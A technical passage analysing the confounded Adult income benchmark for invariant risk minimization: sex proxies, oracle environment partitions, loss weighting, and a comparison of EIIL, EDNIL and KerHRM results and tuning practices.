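A defender of the benchmark can reply that real data never match a causal graph exactly and that a method only needs to find a predictor that is stable enough. Huang and colleagues concede that data may not follow their assumed process. Their results give this reply some support, since IRM with oracle environments is only about one percentage point less accurate on the reversed test set than on the matched one.

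The reply works for accuracy but not for probabilities. A model that correctly classifies 80% of the people in every cell would have 80% accuracy on any resampled version of Adult, whatever the target rates. But when it predicts a high income, it would be right about 87% of the time on the 2022 matched test set and about 70% of the time on the reversed one, because high incomes are much rarer in the reversed set.

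This classifier is completely stable if the task is to sort people into two groups, but its output is unreliable as a probability, such as an 80% chance of a high income. IRM's condition concerns the stability of the output as a probability, so steady accuracy is weak evidence that a model has met the condition across training and test. It is better evidence that the model makes errors at similar rates in the different cells.

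### Proxies for sex

A builder who wants a model to ignore sex might begin by deleting the sex column. A proxy is another column that carries the same information, and Adult has an unusually good one. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, measured how strongly individual values of the other columns reveal sex and race. These are the main results for sex, in the full set of 48,842 records:

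| Column and value | Records | Share of one sex |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship: husband | 19,716 | 100.0% male |
| Relationship: wife | 2,331 | 99.9% female |
| Occupation: private household service | 242 | 94.2% female |
| Marital status: married to a civilian spouse | 22,379 | 88.9% male |

Husbands and wives make up 45% of the file, so the relationship column reveals the sex of nearly half the people. Among the rest, men and women are almost equally common. Lahoti and colleagues trained a linear model to predict sex from the other columns and the income label, and it was right for 84% of people. If it got every husband and wife right, it must also have been right for roughly 70% of the others, whose sex is much harder to predict from the relationship column. The 70% is approximate because the model's sample left out people who were neither Black nor White.

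*Proxy Fairness* (2018) reports experiments on Adult without the sex and race columns, and notes that the husband and wife categories still correlate strongly with gender. This matters far more in confounded Adult than in the original. The multipliers for men apply to husbands and those for women apply to wives, so a model trained without the sex column can still learn the planted correlation from the column containing these categories, and then fail when that correlation is reversed.

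Deleting the relationship column as well still leaves marital status. Being married to a civilian spouse is a weaker sign of sex than being a husband or wife, but it covers slightly more people. Sharma's test flags a value only when it multiplies the odds of belonging to a group by at least 19. Being married to a civilian spouse multiplies the odds of being male by just 3.8, so the test would not flag it, but a model can combine many such weak signals. Sharma credits Weerts and colleagues with the distinction between simple proxies, which are single columns, and complex proxies, which reveal a group only in combination. The 84% figure is the more useful of the two measurements because a test of single values can miss complex proxies.

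Race is much harder to recover. Sharma's test flagged no value for White people and only two for Black people, the birth countries Jamaica and Haiti, which together cover 181 records. A model without the race column would therefore have trouble learning race, but this matters little in the existing versions because their target rates depend on sex alone.

#### How an innocent column becomes misleading

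The resampling also affects columns that aren't obvious stand-ins for sex. Suppose a hypothetical column records long working hours, and 40% of men and 15% of women work them regardless of income. Among people of the same sex, this column is unrelated to income. In the original data, high earners are about 1.2 times as likely as low earners to work long hours, because a larger share of them are men. In the 2021 training set the ratio is about 2.2, because nearly all the high earners there are men. In the test set it is about 0.45, so long hours are associated with low income.

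Working hours presumably help predict income within each sex, and the resampling preserves that part of the relation. The part that comes from sex grows in training and reverses at test. The same is true of every column that is linked to sex among people of equal income, so a model has to separate the two parts of such a column to use the reliable one.

Training on balanced data does not fully solve this. Chaibub Neto, Snyder and colleagues (2020), in *Stable predictions for health related anticausal prediction tasks affected by selection biases*, study data with the same structure, in which selection changes how an attribute $C$ and an outcome $Y$ go together while $P(X \mid C, Y)$ stays fixed. In their simplest linear model, the input is $X = \beta_{XY} Y + \beta_{XC} C + U$, with $U$ as noise. Its covariance with the outcome in the test data is

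$$\text{Cov}(X, Y) = \beta_{XY}\,\text{Var}(Y) + \beta_{XC}\,\text{Cov}(Y, C)$$

The prediction error depends on this covariance, so it changes with $\text{Cov}(Y, C)$ even when the model's coefficients come from data without a planted correlation, because the test inputs still contain the attribute. For Adult, a model that learned from balanced data to treat long hours as a sign of high income would still overestimate income for the many low-income men in the reversed test set and underestimate it for the high-income women.

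Their remedy is to estimate the attribute's contribution to each input and subtract it from both the training and test data. They tried this on movement data from people with and without Parkinson's disease, with the link between disease and age reversed in the test set. Accuracy fell less than with methods that adjusted only the training data, such as matching. But the remedy needs the attribute for every test record, so on Adult it would require the sex column, which many users want to avoid using.

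### What "confounded" means here

Creager and colleagues write that a dataset bias "confounds" the training data. In statistics, confounding usually means that two variables are correlated because they share a cause. The planted correlation comes from choosing records by subgroup and income, not from a shared cause.

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) describes the two mechanisms separately and illustrates selection with film reviews. If a dataset includes only films with many reviews, and horror films get that many only when they are excellent, then horror will correlate with high scores in the dataset. This correlation comes from how the films were selected and would disappear if the dataset included every film.

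When a shift changes only how common a recorded confounder is, comparing people with the same value of the confounder recovers the right probabilities. In the resampled data, comparing non-Black men only with one another still gives odds 35 times too high. Correcting those odds requires the original income rates as well as each person's subgroup.

"Confounded" is a fair description of how the other columns relate to income, though "selected" would be more accurate for the link between sex and income. Sex plausibly influences both working hours and income, for example, so it confounds the relation between them even in the original file, and the resampling makes this distortion much larger. Chaibub Neto and colleagues use "confounded" in this sense, with the attribute as the confounder and selection as a separate part of the graph.

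### Three senses of "spurious"

"Spurious" has a less settled meaning. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed how researchers use the word in 287 papers. Only 12 papers used the statistical definition, under which a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. Researchers far more often objected to a correlation because of its effects, such as failing to generalize (126 papers) or being harmful (80 papers). A paper could be counted in more than one category.

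The sex gap in income in the original Adult data is hard to call spurious in the causal sense. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) gives the classical case of a spurious feature, which is informative about the label even though changing it would not change the label. For example, pizza might happen to get more praise than sushi in a set of restaurant reviews. If sex affected the occupations, hours or pay of women in the 1994 data, many of them would have had different incomes had they been men. The extra correlation that the resampling adds is spurious in this sense, because it reflects no effect of sex on anyone's income.

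*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* also gives a strict definition, under which the link between a label and an attribute is "purely spurious" if the parts of the record that the attribute influences add nothing to a prediction made from the attribute and the remaining parts. The link between income and sex in Adult clearly does not meet this definition, because education, occupation and hours still help predict income when a person's sex, age and country of birth are known.

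*The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, defines a spurious attribute as one that does not predict the label. Sex does predict the label in the original files, so it becomes spurious, in the sense relevant to generalization, only through the resampling.

The remaining sense of "spurious" is moral. Creager and colleagues use it when they say these correlations should count as spurious "to mitigate unequal treatment across groups". This is a judgement about how a model ought to treat people. No causal finding could refute it, because a correlation can be causal and stable and still be a bad basis for a decision about someone.

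The moral judgement does not settle which other columns a model may use, though. One person might object to predictions based on sex but accept those based on education or hours. Another might also object to hours, arguing that unequal childcare explains much of the difference in hours between men and women. The reversed test set scores models the same way under either view, so the model of a lender who regards working hours as fair evidence of income would still lose accuracy for relying on the part of them that correlates with sex.

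## Building oracle environments from the planted correlation

IRM needs environments in which the link between sex and income differs. On a single pooled training set, a model with the lowest average loss has a gradient of zero, so the penalty is zero and IRM returns the same model as ERM.

Splitting the data into random environments does not help either, since the planted correlation is then about equally strong in each one. When Creager and colleagues tried this on Adult-Confounded, IRM reached 94.7% accuracy in training and 17.6% on the test set, where the correlation is reversed.

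Huang and colleagues instead built IRM's environments from the subgroup and the income label. These are oracle environments because building them requires already knowing which correlation is unwanted.

### Two conditions for a useful partition

The two conditions that Huang and colleagues take from Lin and colleagues have an exact form in terms of conditional entropy, $H(Y \mid A)$, the average uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once $A$ is known. For invariant features $X_c$, variant features $X_v$ and environment $E$, they are

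$$H(Y \mid X_c) = H(Y \mid X_c, E)$$

$$H(Y \mid X_v) - H(Y \mid X_v, E) > 0$$

The first condition protects $X_c$, the features a model should keep. If the environment added information about the label beyond what $X_c$ provides, $X_c$ would look unstable and IRM would penalize it. The second condition ensures that the features the model should reject do look unstable.

Lin and colleagues proved that their method needs both conditions. If the first fails, the method drops some invariant features, and if the second fails, it keeps some spurious ones. The proofs cover a simplified setting in which the model selects features from a list.

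Colored MNIST meets the second condition by only 0.014 bits. In its pooled training data, colour alone leaves 0.610 bits of uncertainty about the label, and also knowing whether an image comes from the 80% or the 90% environment lowers this to 0.595.

### Splitting by agreement

A much starker split puts every image whose colour matches its label in one environment and every mismatch in the other. Within either environment, colour determines the label completely, so the remaining uncertainty falls from 0.610 bits to zero. The first condition also holds. Someone who sees the digit's shape learns nothing more about the label from being told that the colour matches, because on Colored MNIST a match is equally likely for both labels and for every shape.

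Creager and colleagues state the general result as their Proposition 1. They measure how badly a partition breaks the invariance condition for a model with score $S(x)$ by the sufficiency gap:

$$\Delta(S, e) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\big|\,\mathbb{E}[y \mid S(x), e_1] - \mathbb{E}[y \mid S(x), e_2]\,\big|\,\big]$$

For a model that uses only a two-valued spurious feature $z$, the environments "$y$ equals $z$" and "$y$ differs from $z$" give the largest possible gap in the chance of a positive label. Records with $z = 1$ always have label 1 in the first environment and label 0 in the second, and records with $z = 0$ have the opposite pattern, so the gap is 1 for every record. In the environments that come with Colored MNIST, the chance of a positive label is 0.1 or 0.2 for one colour and 0.9 or 0.8 for the other, so the gap is 0.1.

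The bigger gap probably produces a better model, but the improvement is modest for a tenfold increase in the gap. On the reversed Colored MNIST test set, IRM reached 65.5% with the given environments. EIIL, which infers its environments from a reference model that relies mostly on colour, reached 68.4%. The standard deviations over ten runs were 2.3 and 2.7, so the difference is about two and a half standard errors.

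#### A large gap is not enough

The sufficiency gap measures only how much the label rate at a given score of the spurious model differs between environments, and a useless partition can also have a gap of 1. Suppose one environment contains all the positive labels and the other all the negative ones. For any model, even one that uses only the digit's shape, the same score then corresponds to a positive label in one environment and a negative label in the other. Creager and colleagues note that this split is also an optimum of their objective. It violates the first entropy condition as badly as possible, since the environment determines the label.

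EDNIL has a training term that favors equal label shares across environments, which guards against splitting the data by label. When Huang and colleagues removed the term, the environments split that way, and EDNIL did about as badly as ERM on the reversed Adult test set.

### The four environments for Adult

For Adult, Huang and colleagues divide the eight cells among four environments:

| Environment | High-income records | Low-income records |
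|---|---|---|
| $e_1$ | Non-Black men | Black women |
| $e_2$ | Non-Black women | Black men |
| $e_3$ | Black men | Non-Black women |
| $e_4$ | Black women | Non-Black men |

Each cell appears exactly once, so every training row belongs to one environment. Within an environment, the subgroup determines the label. In $e_1$, for instance, all the non-Black men have high incomes and all the Black women have low ones.

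Environments $e_1$ and $e_4$ contain the same two subgroups with the labels swapped, and $e_2$ and $e_3$ do the same with a different pair. The table therefore describes two agreement splits like those in Colored MNIST, one for each pair of subgroups. At the 2022 rates, income has 0.469 bits of uncertainty given the subgroup and none given both the subgroup and the environment.

The correlations of income with sex and with race also reverse separately across the environments. The high earners are men in $e_1$ and $e_3$ and women in $e_2$ and $e_4$. By race, the high earners are non-Black people in $e_1$ and $e_2$ and Black people in $e_3$ and $e_4$. All four combinations occur, so neither sex nor race alone predicts income in the same direction in every environment.

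#### Sizes and label rates

With the approximate subgroup sizes and the 2022 training rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the environments come out as follows:

| Environment | High-income rows | Low-income rows | Total | High income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e_1$ | 18,180 | 1,400 | 19,600 | 93% |
| $e_2$ | 920 | 160 | 1,080 | 85% |
| $e_3$ | 1,410 | 8,280 | 9,700 | 15% |
| $e_4$ | 160 | 2,020 | 2,180 | 7% |

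The environment sizes differ by a factor of 18. The two large environments contain the 90% of people who fit the planted correlation, and the two small ones contain the rest. A stronger planted correlation would shrink the small environments, leaving about 650 rows in $e_2$ at the 2021 rates. The last column would not change, because it depends only on the relative sizes of the two subgroups in each environment.

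### Unequal label rates

The last column conflicts with the causal graph behind EDNIL, which makes the environment independent of the label. In the oracle partition, the environment alone is enough to guess the income label correctly 90% of the time, and it removes about 0.50 of the 0.95 bits of uncertainty about income. Education and occupation are far from determining income, so the environment adds information beyond what they provide, and the first entropy condition fails.

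In *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) define a label balance criterion, which requires the same ratio of labels in every environment. They prove that when a partition built from the spurious feature and the label violates this criterion, no model can both satisfy IRM's invariance condition and ignore the spurious feature.

The reason is visible from Bayes' rule. Suppose a score has the same distribution for all high earners whatever their subgroup, and likewise for all low earners. Then

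$$\frac{P(y=1 \mid s, e)}{P(y=0 \mid s, e)} = \frac{p(s \mid y=1)}{p(s \mid y=0)} \times \frac{P(y=1 \mid e)}{P(y=0 \mid e)}$$

The first factor is the same in every environment, but the second is about 13 in $e_1$ and 0.08 in $e_4$. At the same score, the odds of high income are therefore nearly 170 times as high in $e_1$ as in $e_4$. The oracle is supposed to lead to this kind of score, but it violates IRM's condition.

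The theorem assumes that useful and spurious features are independent among records with the same label, which is doubtful for Adult. Chen and colleagues also tested the criterion on a version of Colored MNIST with a second misleading cue, a patch on the image. With ideal groups and balanced labels, IRM reached 70.2% on the test set. Accuracy fell to 59.4% when they unbalanced the groups by halving the estimated share of one label.

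#### How much the penalty notices

The practical penalty, IRMv1, is more forgiving than the condition it stands in for. Take a model that always gives a score of $+s$ or $-s$, and so has the same confidence $c$ in every answer. If it is right for a share $a_e$ of environment $e$, the gradient there is

$$s\,(c - a_e)$$

If the model is right for 80% of the people in every cell and is 80% confident, its gradient is zero in all four environments, whatever their label rates, so the penalty is zero. But its high-income predictions are right 98% of the time in $e_1$ and 24% of the time in $e_4$, so IRM's condition fails badly.

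Suppose the model is right for 70% of high earners and 90% of low earners, again equally in every subgroup. Its accuracy is about 71% in $e_1$, where nearly everyone has a high income, and 89% in $e_4$. The penalty is now positive, although the model treats the four subgroups identically. With these label rates, the oracle pushes a model towards equal accuracy on high and low earners, which is unrelated to sex or race.

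#### Balanced class weights

Balancing the labels within each environment would remove this side effect. Huang and colleagues say they did this for the oracle on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They do not mention class weights for Adult, and the instructions published with their code do not cover how to set up the oracle runs.

Anyone reproducing the oracle has to choose whether to use balanced class weights. These weights give both labels equal total weight in every environment, so each of the eight cells supplies one eighth of the training loss. One of those cells, high-income Black women, has about 160 rows, copied from at most 94 or so different people. Without class weights, that cell supplies under 2% of the loss.

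### What equal weighting does before the penalty

The IRMv1 objective sums the average loss of each environment, so a row in an environment of $n_e$ rows has weight $1/n_e$. Creager and colleagues point out that this gives rows in smaller environments more weight. The weighting has a marked effect with the oracle partition.

Write $n_a$ for the number of non-Black men and $n_b$ for the number of Black women, and let $q$ be the men's planted rate of high income, so that the women's is $1-q$. High-income non-Black men are in $e_1$, and their total weight is

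$$\frac{q\,n_a}{q\,n_a + q\,n_b} = \frac{n_a}{n_a + n_b}$$

Low-income non-Black men are in $e_4$, and their total weight is

$$\frac{(1-q)\,n_a}{(1-q)\,n_a + (1-q)\,n_b} = \frac{n_a}{n_a + n_b}$$

The rate $q$ cancels from both weights, leaving them equal, so high-income examples carry half of the non-Black men's total weight in the loss. The same steps give one half for Black women and, using $e_2$ and $e_3$, for the other two subgroups. This removes the planted correlation from the objective before $\lambda$ is applied.

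On the pooled data, a model that uses only sex, with 90% confidence, has an average loss of 0.33, against 0.69 for a model that gives everyone a 50% chance. Summed over the four oracle environments, the sex model's loss is 4.8 and the 50% model's is 2.8, so relying on sex alone is worse than guessing even with a penalty of zero.

Colored MNIST's given environments are equal in size, so summing their losses gives no examples extra weight, and the colour model has the lower loss until $\lambda$ exceeds roughly 19. With the agreement split, however, the summed loss is 2.1 for the colour model and 1.1 for the shape model, so the shape model has the lower loss even at $\lambda = 0$. EIIL's advantage over the given environments may therefore come partly from weighting rather than from a stronger invariance signal. Training on EIIL's inferred environments without the penalty would separate the two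 effects, but Creager and colleagues report such a run only for Adult.

In that run, EIIL scored 79.8% on the reversed test set with the penalty and 69.2% without it. Ordinary training (ERM) scored 31.1% in the paper's main comparison. Weighting by inferred environment thus accounts for roughly four fifths of the improvement, and the penalty accounts for the other ten points or so. The split might be different with the oracle's environments, which are not the ones EIIL infers, but it would still be a mistake to credit an oracle's whole advantage over ERM to invariance.

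#### What remains for the penalty

Like resampling, weighting does not change the mix of records within each cell. Without a penalty, the oracle therefore trains a model for the balanced test set, except for the relative sizes of the subgroups.

In such data, sex can still help predict income once the other columns are known, and working hours still help predict sex. The IRM penalty can act on these remaining links, and any benefit specific to IRM must come from them.

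#### When the cancellation fails

The derivation needs the paired subgroups to have high-income rates that add up to one. Both existing versions satisfy this, but a variant with different rates by race might not. If a builder planted high incomes for 95% of non-Black men, 75% of Black men, 25% of Black women and 5% of non-Black women, the published pairing would put Black women's high-income rows in an environment of 1,400 rows and their low-income rows in one of about 20,400. After weighting, 83% of Black women would count as having high incomes, so the oracle would replace one planted correlation with another.

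Pairing non-Black men with non-Black women and Black men with Black women restores the cancellation, because 0.95 + 0.05 and 0.75 + 0.25 both equal one. One can quickly check any partition by weighting each row by $1/n_e$ and tabulating the weighted rate of high income by subgroup.

### A two-way split by sex

The target rates in the existing versions depend only on sex, so a simpler oracle is possible. It puts the people who fit the planted correlation (high-income men and low-income women) in one environment, and low-income men and high-income women in the other. This is the partition of Proposition 1 with sex as the spurious feature.

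At the 2022 rates, the environments have about 29,300 and 3,300 rows. Sex determines the label in each, so the second entropy condition holds as strongly as it does for the four-way oracle. The label rates are 67% and 33%. They differ because men outnumber women, but by far less than 93% and 7%. The environment now provides only 0.03 bits of information about income, compared with 0.50.

Adding the two average losses again makes the weighted rate of high income one half in every subgroup, and this time the subgroups also keep their original relative sizes. The table shows each subgroup's share of the total training loss under each scheme.

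| Subgroup | Ordinary training | Four environments | Four, with balanced class weights | Two environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Black men | 62% | 46% | 25% | 62% |
| Non-Black women | 28% | 43% | 25% | 28% |
| Black men | 5% | 7% | 25% | 5% |
| Black women | 5% | 4% | 25% | 5% |
| High-income rate within each subgroup | 90% or 10% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A difference in score between two of these oracles could therefore come from how much they count each subgroup, with invariance playing no part.

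The two-way split would be the wrong choice for a dataset that also plants a separate correlation with race. Chen and colleagues analyse such a case, with two binary spurious features that are independent given the label. Splitting by agreement with the stronger feature leaves the weaker one equally predictive in both environments, so an invariant model can still use it. On their digits with colour and patch cues, an exact split of this kind gave 63.9% on the test set, compared with 70.2% for groups that accounted for both cues. The best possible score was 75%.

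The four-way table avoids this problem because the correlations of race and sex with the label both reverse. On the published versions, the two-way split also avoids it and changes the label rates less. Making each subgroup its own environment is closer to the fairness criterion of group sufficiency, and it keeps the 90% and 10% rates when the losses are summed.

### Comparing the oracle with plain reweighting

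If the partition removes the planted correlation by weighting, the natural baseline for oracle IRM is ordinary training with example weights. Both methods need the subgroup and label of every training row, but weighted training has no penalty to tune.

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, study this kind of training, which they call joint balancing. For group $Z$ and label $Y$, each record gets the weight

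$$\frac{P(Y)\,P(Z)}{P(Y, Z)}$$

Reweighting makes group and label independent while preserving the overall share of each. On the 2022 training set, high-income men would get a weight of about 0.7 and low-income men about 3.6. After weighting, 64% of every subgroup would have a high income.

Balancing the data is sometimes enough. The researchers marked handwritten digits with a band of red or blue noise that was strongly correlated with the label. On test data without the correlation, a model trained on the original data reached 72% accuracy, and one trained on balanced data reached 88%. Their theory guarantees such a result when the useful features are independent of the group among records with the same label, and the remaining features add no information about the label once the group is known.

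Balancing works less well in other tasks. In one, the model had to predict whether readers would rate a product review as helpful, and the researchers planted a correlation between the rating and altered spellings of common words. Balancing made accuracy stable, at 57% on the balanced training distribution and 58% on data without the correlation, but training on the original data with a penalty did better. In this task the review text plausibly causes the rating, much as education and occupation plausibly cause income, so the guarantee does not extend to Adult.

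Combining balancing with a penalty can also make results worse. On the review data, a penalty that made predictions independent of the planted feature worked well without balancing. After balancing, moderate strengths of the same penalty made performance less stable. Balancing had created a new dependence between the planted feature and the useful part of the text, so the penalty removed useful information. That penalty differs from IRM's, so the result doesn't carry over directly. But oracle IRM also combines balancing with a penalty, and one or the other may not help.

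A comparison that could separate them would include these runs, with the same network and the same effort spent on tuning each:

- ordinary training without weights
- joint balancing by subgroup and label
- the oracle environments with $\lambda = 0$
- the oracle environments with the penalty

The difference between the last two runs is the effect of the penalty. Joint balancing and the oracle with $\lambda = 0$ both remove the planted correlation, so the difference between them comes from the relative weights of the subgroups and the overall share of high incomes. Huang and colleagues report the first and last runs, and the difference between those two combines all of these effects.

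### Whether the oracle is an upper bound

Huang and colleagues describe the oracle as a way to obtain the "upper-bound performance of IRM", but its score is not an upper bound on accuracy. A rule that predicts high income for women and low income for men would score 90% on the reversed test set, well above any IRM result, and ERM beats the oracle on the matched test set.

Proposition 1 does not make the oracle's accuracy an upper bound for IRM either, because it concerns how strongly a partition exposes a model that relies on the spurious feature, not the accuracy that the partition leads to. The label rates of the four-way oracle are a specific reason to think IRM could do better with another partition. On Colored MNIST, EIIL has already outperformed IRM trained with the supplied environments, though those environments were not built by agreement. On the 2022 version of that dataset, where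 the oracle does use the agreement split, EDNIL matched the oracle at 75.2% on the reversed test set without environment labels.

The description is fair in a narrower comparison, where several methods infer environments and then train the same IRM model on them, with the same network and tuning. The oracle then estimates how well IRM training works when environment inference makes no mistakes about subgroup or label. If an inference method scores well below the oracle on the reversed set, better environments could probably close some of the gap. A method that scores close to the oracle has recovered most of the benefit of this partition, including the part that weighting alone would have provided.

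## Running the methods and choosing their settings

EIIL and EDNIL build environments without subgroup labels. Both try to split the training data so that a model relying on the planted correlation is right far more often in one part than in another, then train a classifier with IRM across the parts. EIIL infers the split once, while EDNIL revises it as the classifier trains.

### How EIIL works

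1. Train a reference model, usually with ERM on the pooled data, and freeze it.
2. Assign every training record to one of two environments so that the reference model's IRMv1 penalty is as large as possible.
3. Train a new model from scratch with IRM on those environments.

The 32,561 records can be split in far too many ways to try them all, so Creager and colleagues give each record a probability $q_i$ of belonging to the first environment. The probabilities start at random, and an optimizer adjusts them over 10,000 steps. They then randomly assign each record to one of the two environments according to its probability.

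For a two-class problem, the best split has a simple form. Each record contributes $g_i = (\hat{y}_i - y_i)\,\Phi(x_i)$ to the gradient inside the penalty, and the second step maximizes

$$\Big|\frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_i\, g_i\Big| + \Big|\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (1-q_i)\, g_i\Big|$$

The term $g_i$ is negative if the reference model classifies the record correctly and positive if it does not. Terms of opposite sign cancel within an environment, so the optimal split, which maximizes the total, puts all the correctly classified records in one environment and all the misclassified ones in the other.

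When the reference model was very confident, Creager and colleagues found the same split with a quicker version of this step that first groups records by score. On Colored MNIST, the quicker version led to 69.0% accuracy on the reversed test set, compared with 68.4% for the gradient version. They also list a split by label as an optimum, but it is one only if the penalty treats each group of scores separately.

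If the reference model predicted income from sex alone, its mistakes would be the low-income men and the high-income women, and EIIL would recover the two-way split by sex. The more the model uses education and occupation, the less its mistakes match the planted correlation, so a better reference model can make EIIL perform worse.

Creager and colleagues showed this on Colored MNIST by varying the label noise. With more than 20% noise, ERM relied on colour and EIIL did at least as well as IRM with the supplied environments. With less than 10%, ERM learned the digits' shapes and EIIL failed. A hand-coded reference model that used only colour worked well at every noise level.

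Mishra and Liu (2022), in *Repeated Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, tried to make the reference model more biased. They retrained it on the larger inferred environment, where the spurious feature should be even more predictive, then inferred the environments again, and repeated this up to nine times. This helped substantially on digits pasted onto photographs when about 98.5% of the training images had the usual background for their digit. It made little difference on Colored MNIST, where the first reference model already relied on colour. They did not test it on Adult.

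### How EDNIL works

EDNIL alternates between training a model that infers the environments and training the invariant classifier. Only the classifier is needed at test time.

The inference model is a neural network with a shared body $\Psi$ and several output heads $f^e$, one for each environment. Each head is a separate guess at how the features relate to income. A record tends to go to the environment whose head predicts its label best:

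$$P(e \mid x, y) = \frac{\exp(-\ell(f^e(\Psi(x)), y)/\tau)}{\sum_{e'} \exp(-\ell(f^{e'}(\Psi(x)), y)/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how decisive the assignment is. Suppose one head predicts high incomes for men and low incomes for women, and another predicts the reverse. For a high-income man, the first head gives the true label a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.1. With cross-entropy loss and $\tau = 0.5$, he belongs to the first environment with probability $0.9^2/(0.9^2+0.1^2)$, or about 99%.

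Huang and colleagues train this network on the sum of three losses, with adjustable weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ on the second and third:

$$L_{EI} = L_{ED} + \beta L_{LI} + \gamma L_{IP}$$

The environment diversification loss, $L_{ED}$, is low when each record clearly belongs to one environment. Minimizing it improves the best head's prediction for a record and worsens the other heads' predictions, so the heads' predictions diverge. Records in smaller environments get more weight, up to a cap.

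The label independence loss, $L_{LI}$, penalizes splitting the data by income. It is low when the environment reveals little about income, so EDNIL is unlikely to produce the four oracle environments. The two-way split by sex gives a much lower loss.

The invariance preserving loss, $L_{IP}$, uses the second model, the invariant classifier. It is the variance of that classifier's average loss across environments, with the classifier held fixed. For example, if the heads began to separate people by education, a classifier that relied on education would probably do better in some environments than in others, which would raise $L_{IP}$. The loss therefore discourages partitions based on features that the classifier already uses.

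The invariant classifier then takes a training step with the IRM objective, with each record assigned to its most probable environment. Environments with less certain assignments get less weight, which reduces the effect of poor partitions early in training.

Creager and colleagues had also tried alternating between the two tasks and found no benefit. Their version had no counterpart to $L_{LI}$ or $L_{IP}$, which may explain why their result differed. When choosing settings, it also matters that EDNIL's heads can assign an environment to any labelled record, whereas EIIL's probabilities exist only for the training records.

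### The 2021 scores

Creager and colleagues used a network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units for every method. They applied the IRM penalty only in the last 500 training steps, after finding that EIIL was somewhat sensitive to how long the penalty was applied. The first three rows below are their main comparison, and the last three are an ablation, which removes parts of the method to see what each contributes. All figures are percentages.

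| Method | Reversed test | Training |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 31.1 ± 4.4 | 92.7 ± 0.5 |
| ARL | 61.3 ± 1.7 | 72.1 ± 3.6 |
| EIIL | 78.8 ± 1.4 | 69.7 ± 1.6 |
| EIIL, ablation run | 79.8 ± 1.1 | 68.7 ± 1.7 |
| EIIL without the penalty | 69.2 ± 2.8 | 78.6 ± 2.0 |
| IRM on random environments | 17.6 ± 1.6 | 94.7 ± 0.1 |

EIIL beats ARL by 17.5 points and ERM by nearly 48 on the reversed test set. It scores higher there than in training because it classifies people who don't fit the planted correlation more accurately than people who do.

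ERM's training accuracy of 92.7% is oddly low. ERM should be able to learn to predict high income for every man and low income for every woman, which would be right for 94% of the training data. IRM on random environments is almost the same as ERM, yet it scored two points higher in training and 13.5 points lower at test. The likely reason is that Creager and colleagues chose ERM's settings by its score on the reversed test set, which favors a model that has not fully learned the planted correlation. A more thoroughly trained ERM baseline would have scored even lower at test.

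### The 2022 scores

Huang and colleagues used one hidden layer of 96 units and processed the whole training set at each step. An EDNIL run took about a minute on one graphics card. Their comparison included KerHRM (kernelized heterogeneous risk minimization), which alternates between invariant learning and clustering the data to find environments. Instead of training a neural network directly, KerHRM uses an approximation based on linear regression, and this approximation takes a lot of computation when the model or dataset is large.

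| Method | Reversed | Balanced | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 40.7 ± 0.5 | 66.8 ± 0.3 | 92.4 ± 0.1 |
| EIIL | 70.2 ± 1.7 | 73.5 ± 0.5 | 76.2 ± 0.4 |
| KerHRM, all ten runs | 67.9 ± 9.3 | 75.1 ± 4.0 | 82.4 ± 3.9 |
| KerHRM, best five runs | 75.6 ± 1.9 | 78.5 ± 0.3 | 81.2 ± 1.8 |
| EDNIL | 77.5 ± 0.3 | 79.1 ± 0.4 | 80.7 ± 0.4 |
| EDNIL without $L_{LI}$ ($\beta=0$) | 41.3 ± 0.7 | 66.7 ± 0.1 | 91.8 ± 0.0 |
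| EDNIL without $L_{IP}$ ($\gamma=0$) | 72.5 ± 3.3 | 75.4 ± 1.6 | 78.2 ± 2.4 |
| IRM, oracle environments | 78.8 ± 0.4 | 79.3 ± 0.3 | 79.9 ± 0.4 |

EDNIL has the best score on the reversed set of the methods that infer their environments, 1.3 points below the oracle. Without the extra loss $L_{LI}$, it scores within a point of ERM. Without the other extra loss, $L_{IP}$, it loses five points on the reversed set and varies much more between runs, leaving it only 2.3 points ahead of EIIL. Most of EDNIL's lead over EIIL therefore depends on $L_{IP}$, which gives the inference model feedback from the invariant classifier.

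Because KerHRM was unstable, Huang and colleagues added a second row that averages the best five of its ten runs. They probably ranked the runs by their results on one of the other test sets, which a user would not have when deciding which run to keep. They cannot have ranked them by matched accuracy, because the chosen five average 81.2% on the matched set, below the 82.4% for all ten.

The averages also imply that the other five runs scored about 60% on the reversed set. KerHRM's good runs score within two points of EDNIL's average on that set, so EDNIL's main advantage over KerHRM is reliability. The row for all ten runs is the fair one to compare with the other methods.

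### How the two teams chose settings

Researchers usually choose settings by accuracy on held-back training data. On confounded Adult, this favours the wrong models because the held-back data also contain the planted correlation. ERM has the highest matched accuracy in the 2022 table, and EDNIL without $L_{LI}$ scores 11 points higher than the full method on this measure.

#### Tuning on the reversed test set

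Creager and colleagues tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method, scored each one on the reversed test set and kept the best. They call the results "overly optimistic for each method" because a real user would not have data from the shifted distribution. They add that the ordering of the methods can still be compared.

This defence works only if the methods are about equally sensitive to their settings. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 20 tries is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. The search would therefore add about 6 points to a method whose scores have a standard deviation of 3 points across combinations, and about 15 points if the standard deviation were 8. EIIL's lead over ERM is too large for this effect to explain. Its lead over ARL is less secure, particularly because Creager and colleagues do not report how much either method's scores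 varied during the search.

#### Tuning on inferred environments

Huang and colleagues held back 10% of the training data instead. They used EDNIL's inference model to divide these records into environments and kept the settings with the highest accuracy in the worst environment. They searched over two to five environments, values of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ from 0.2 to 10, temperatures from 0.05 to 0.5, and four penalty strengths from 2 to 1,000.

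The rule works well if the inferred environments separate people who fit the planted correlation from those who break it. A model that predicted from sex alone would then be right for everyone in one environment and no one in the other, so its worst score would be zero, compared with 80% for a model that was right for 80% of the people in each environment.

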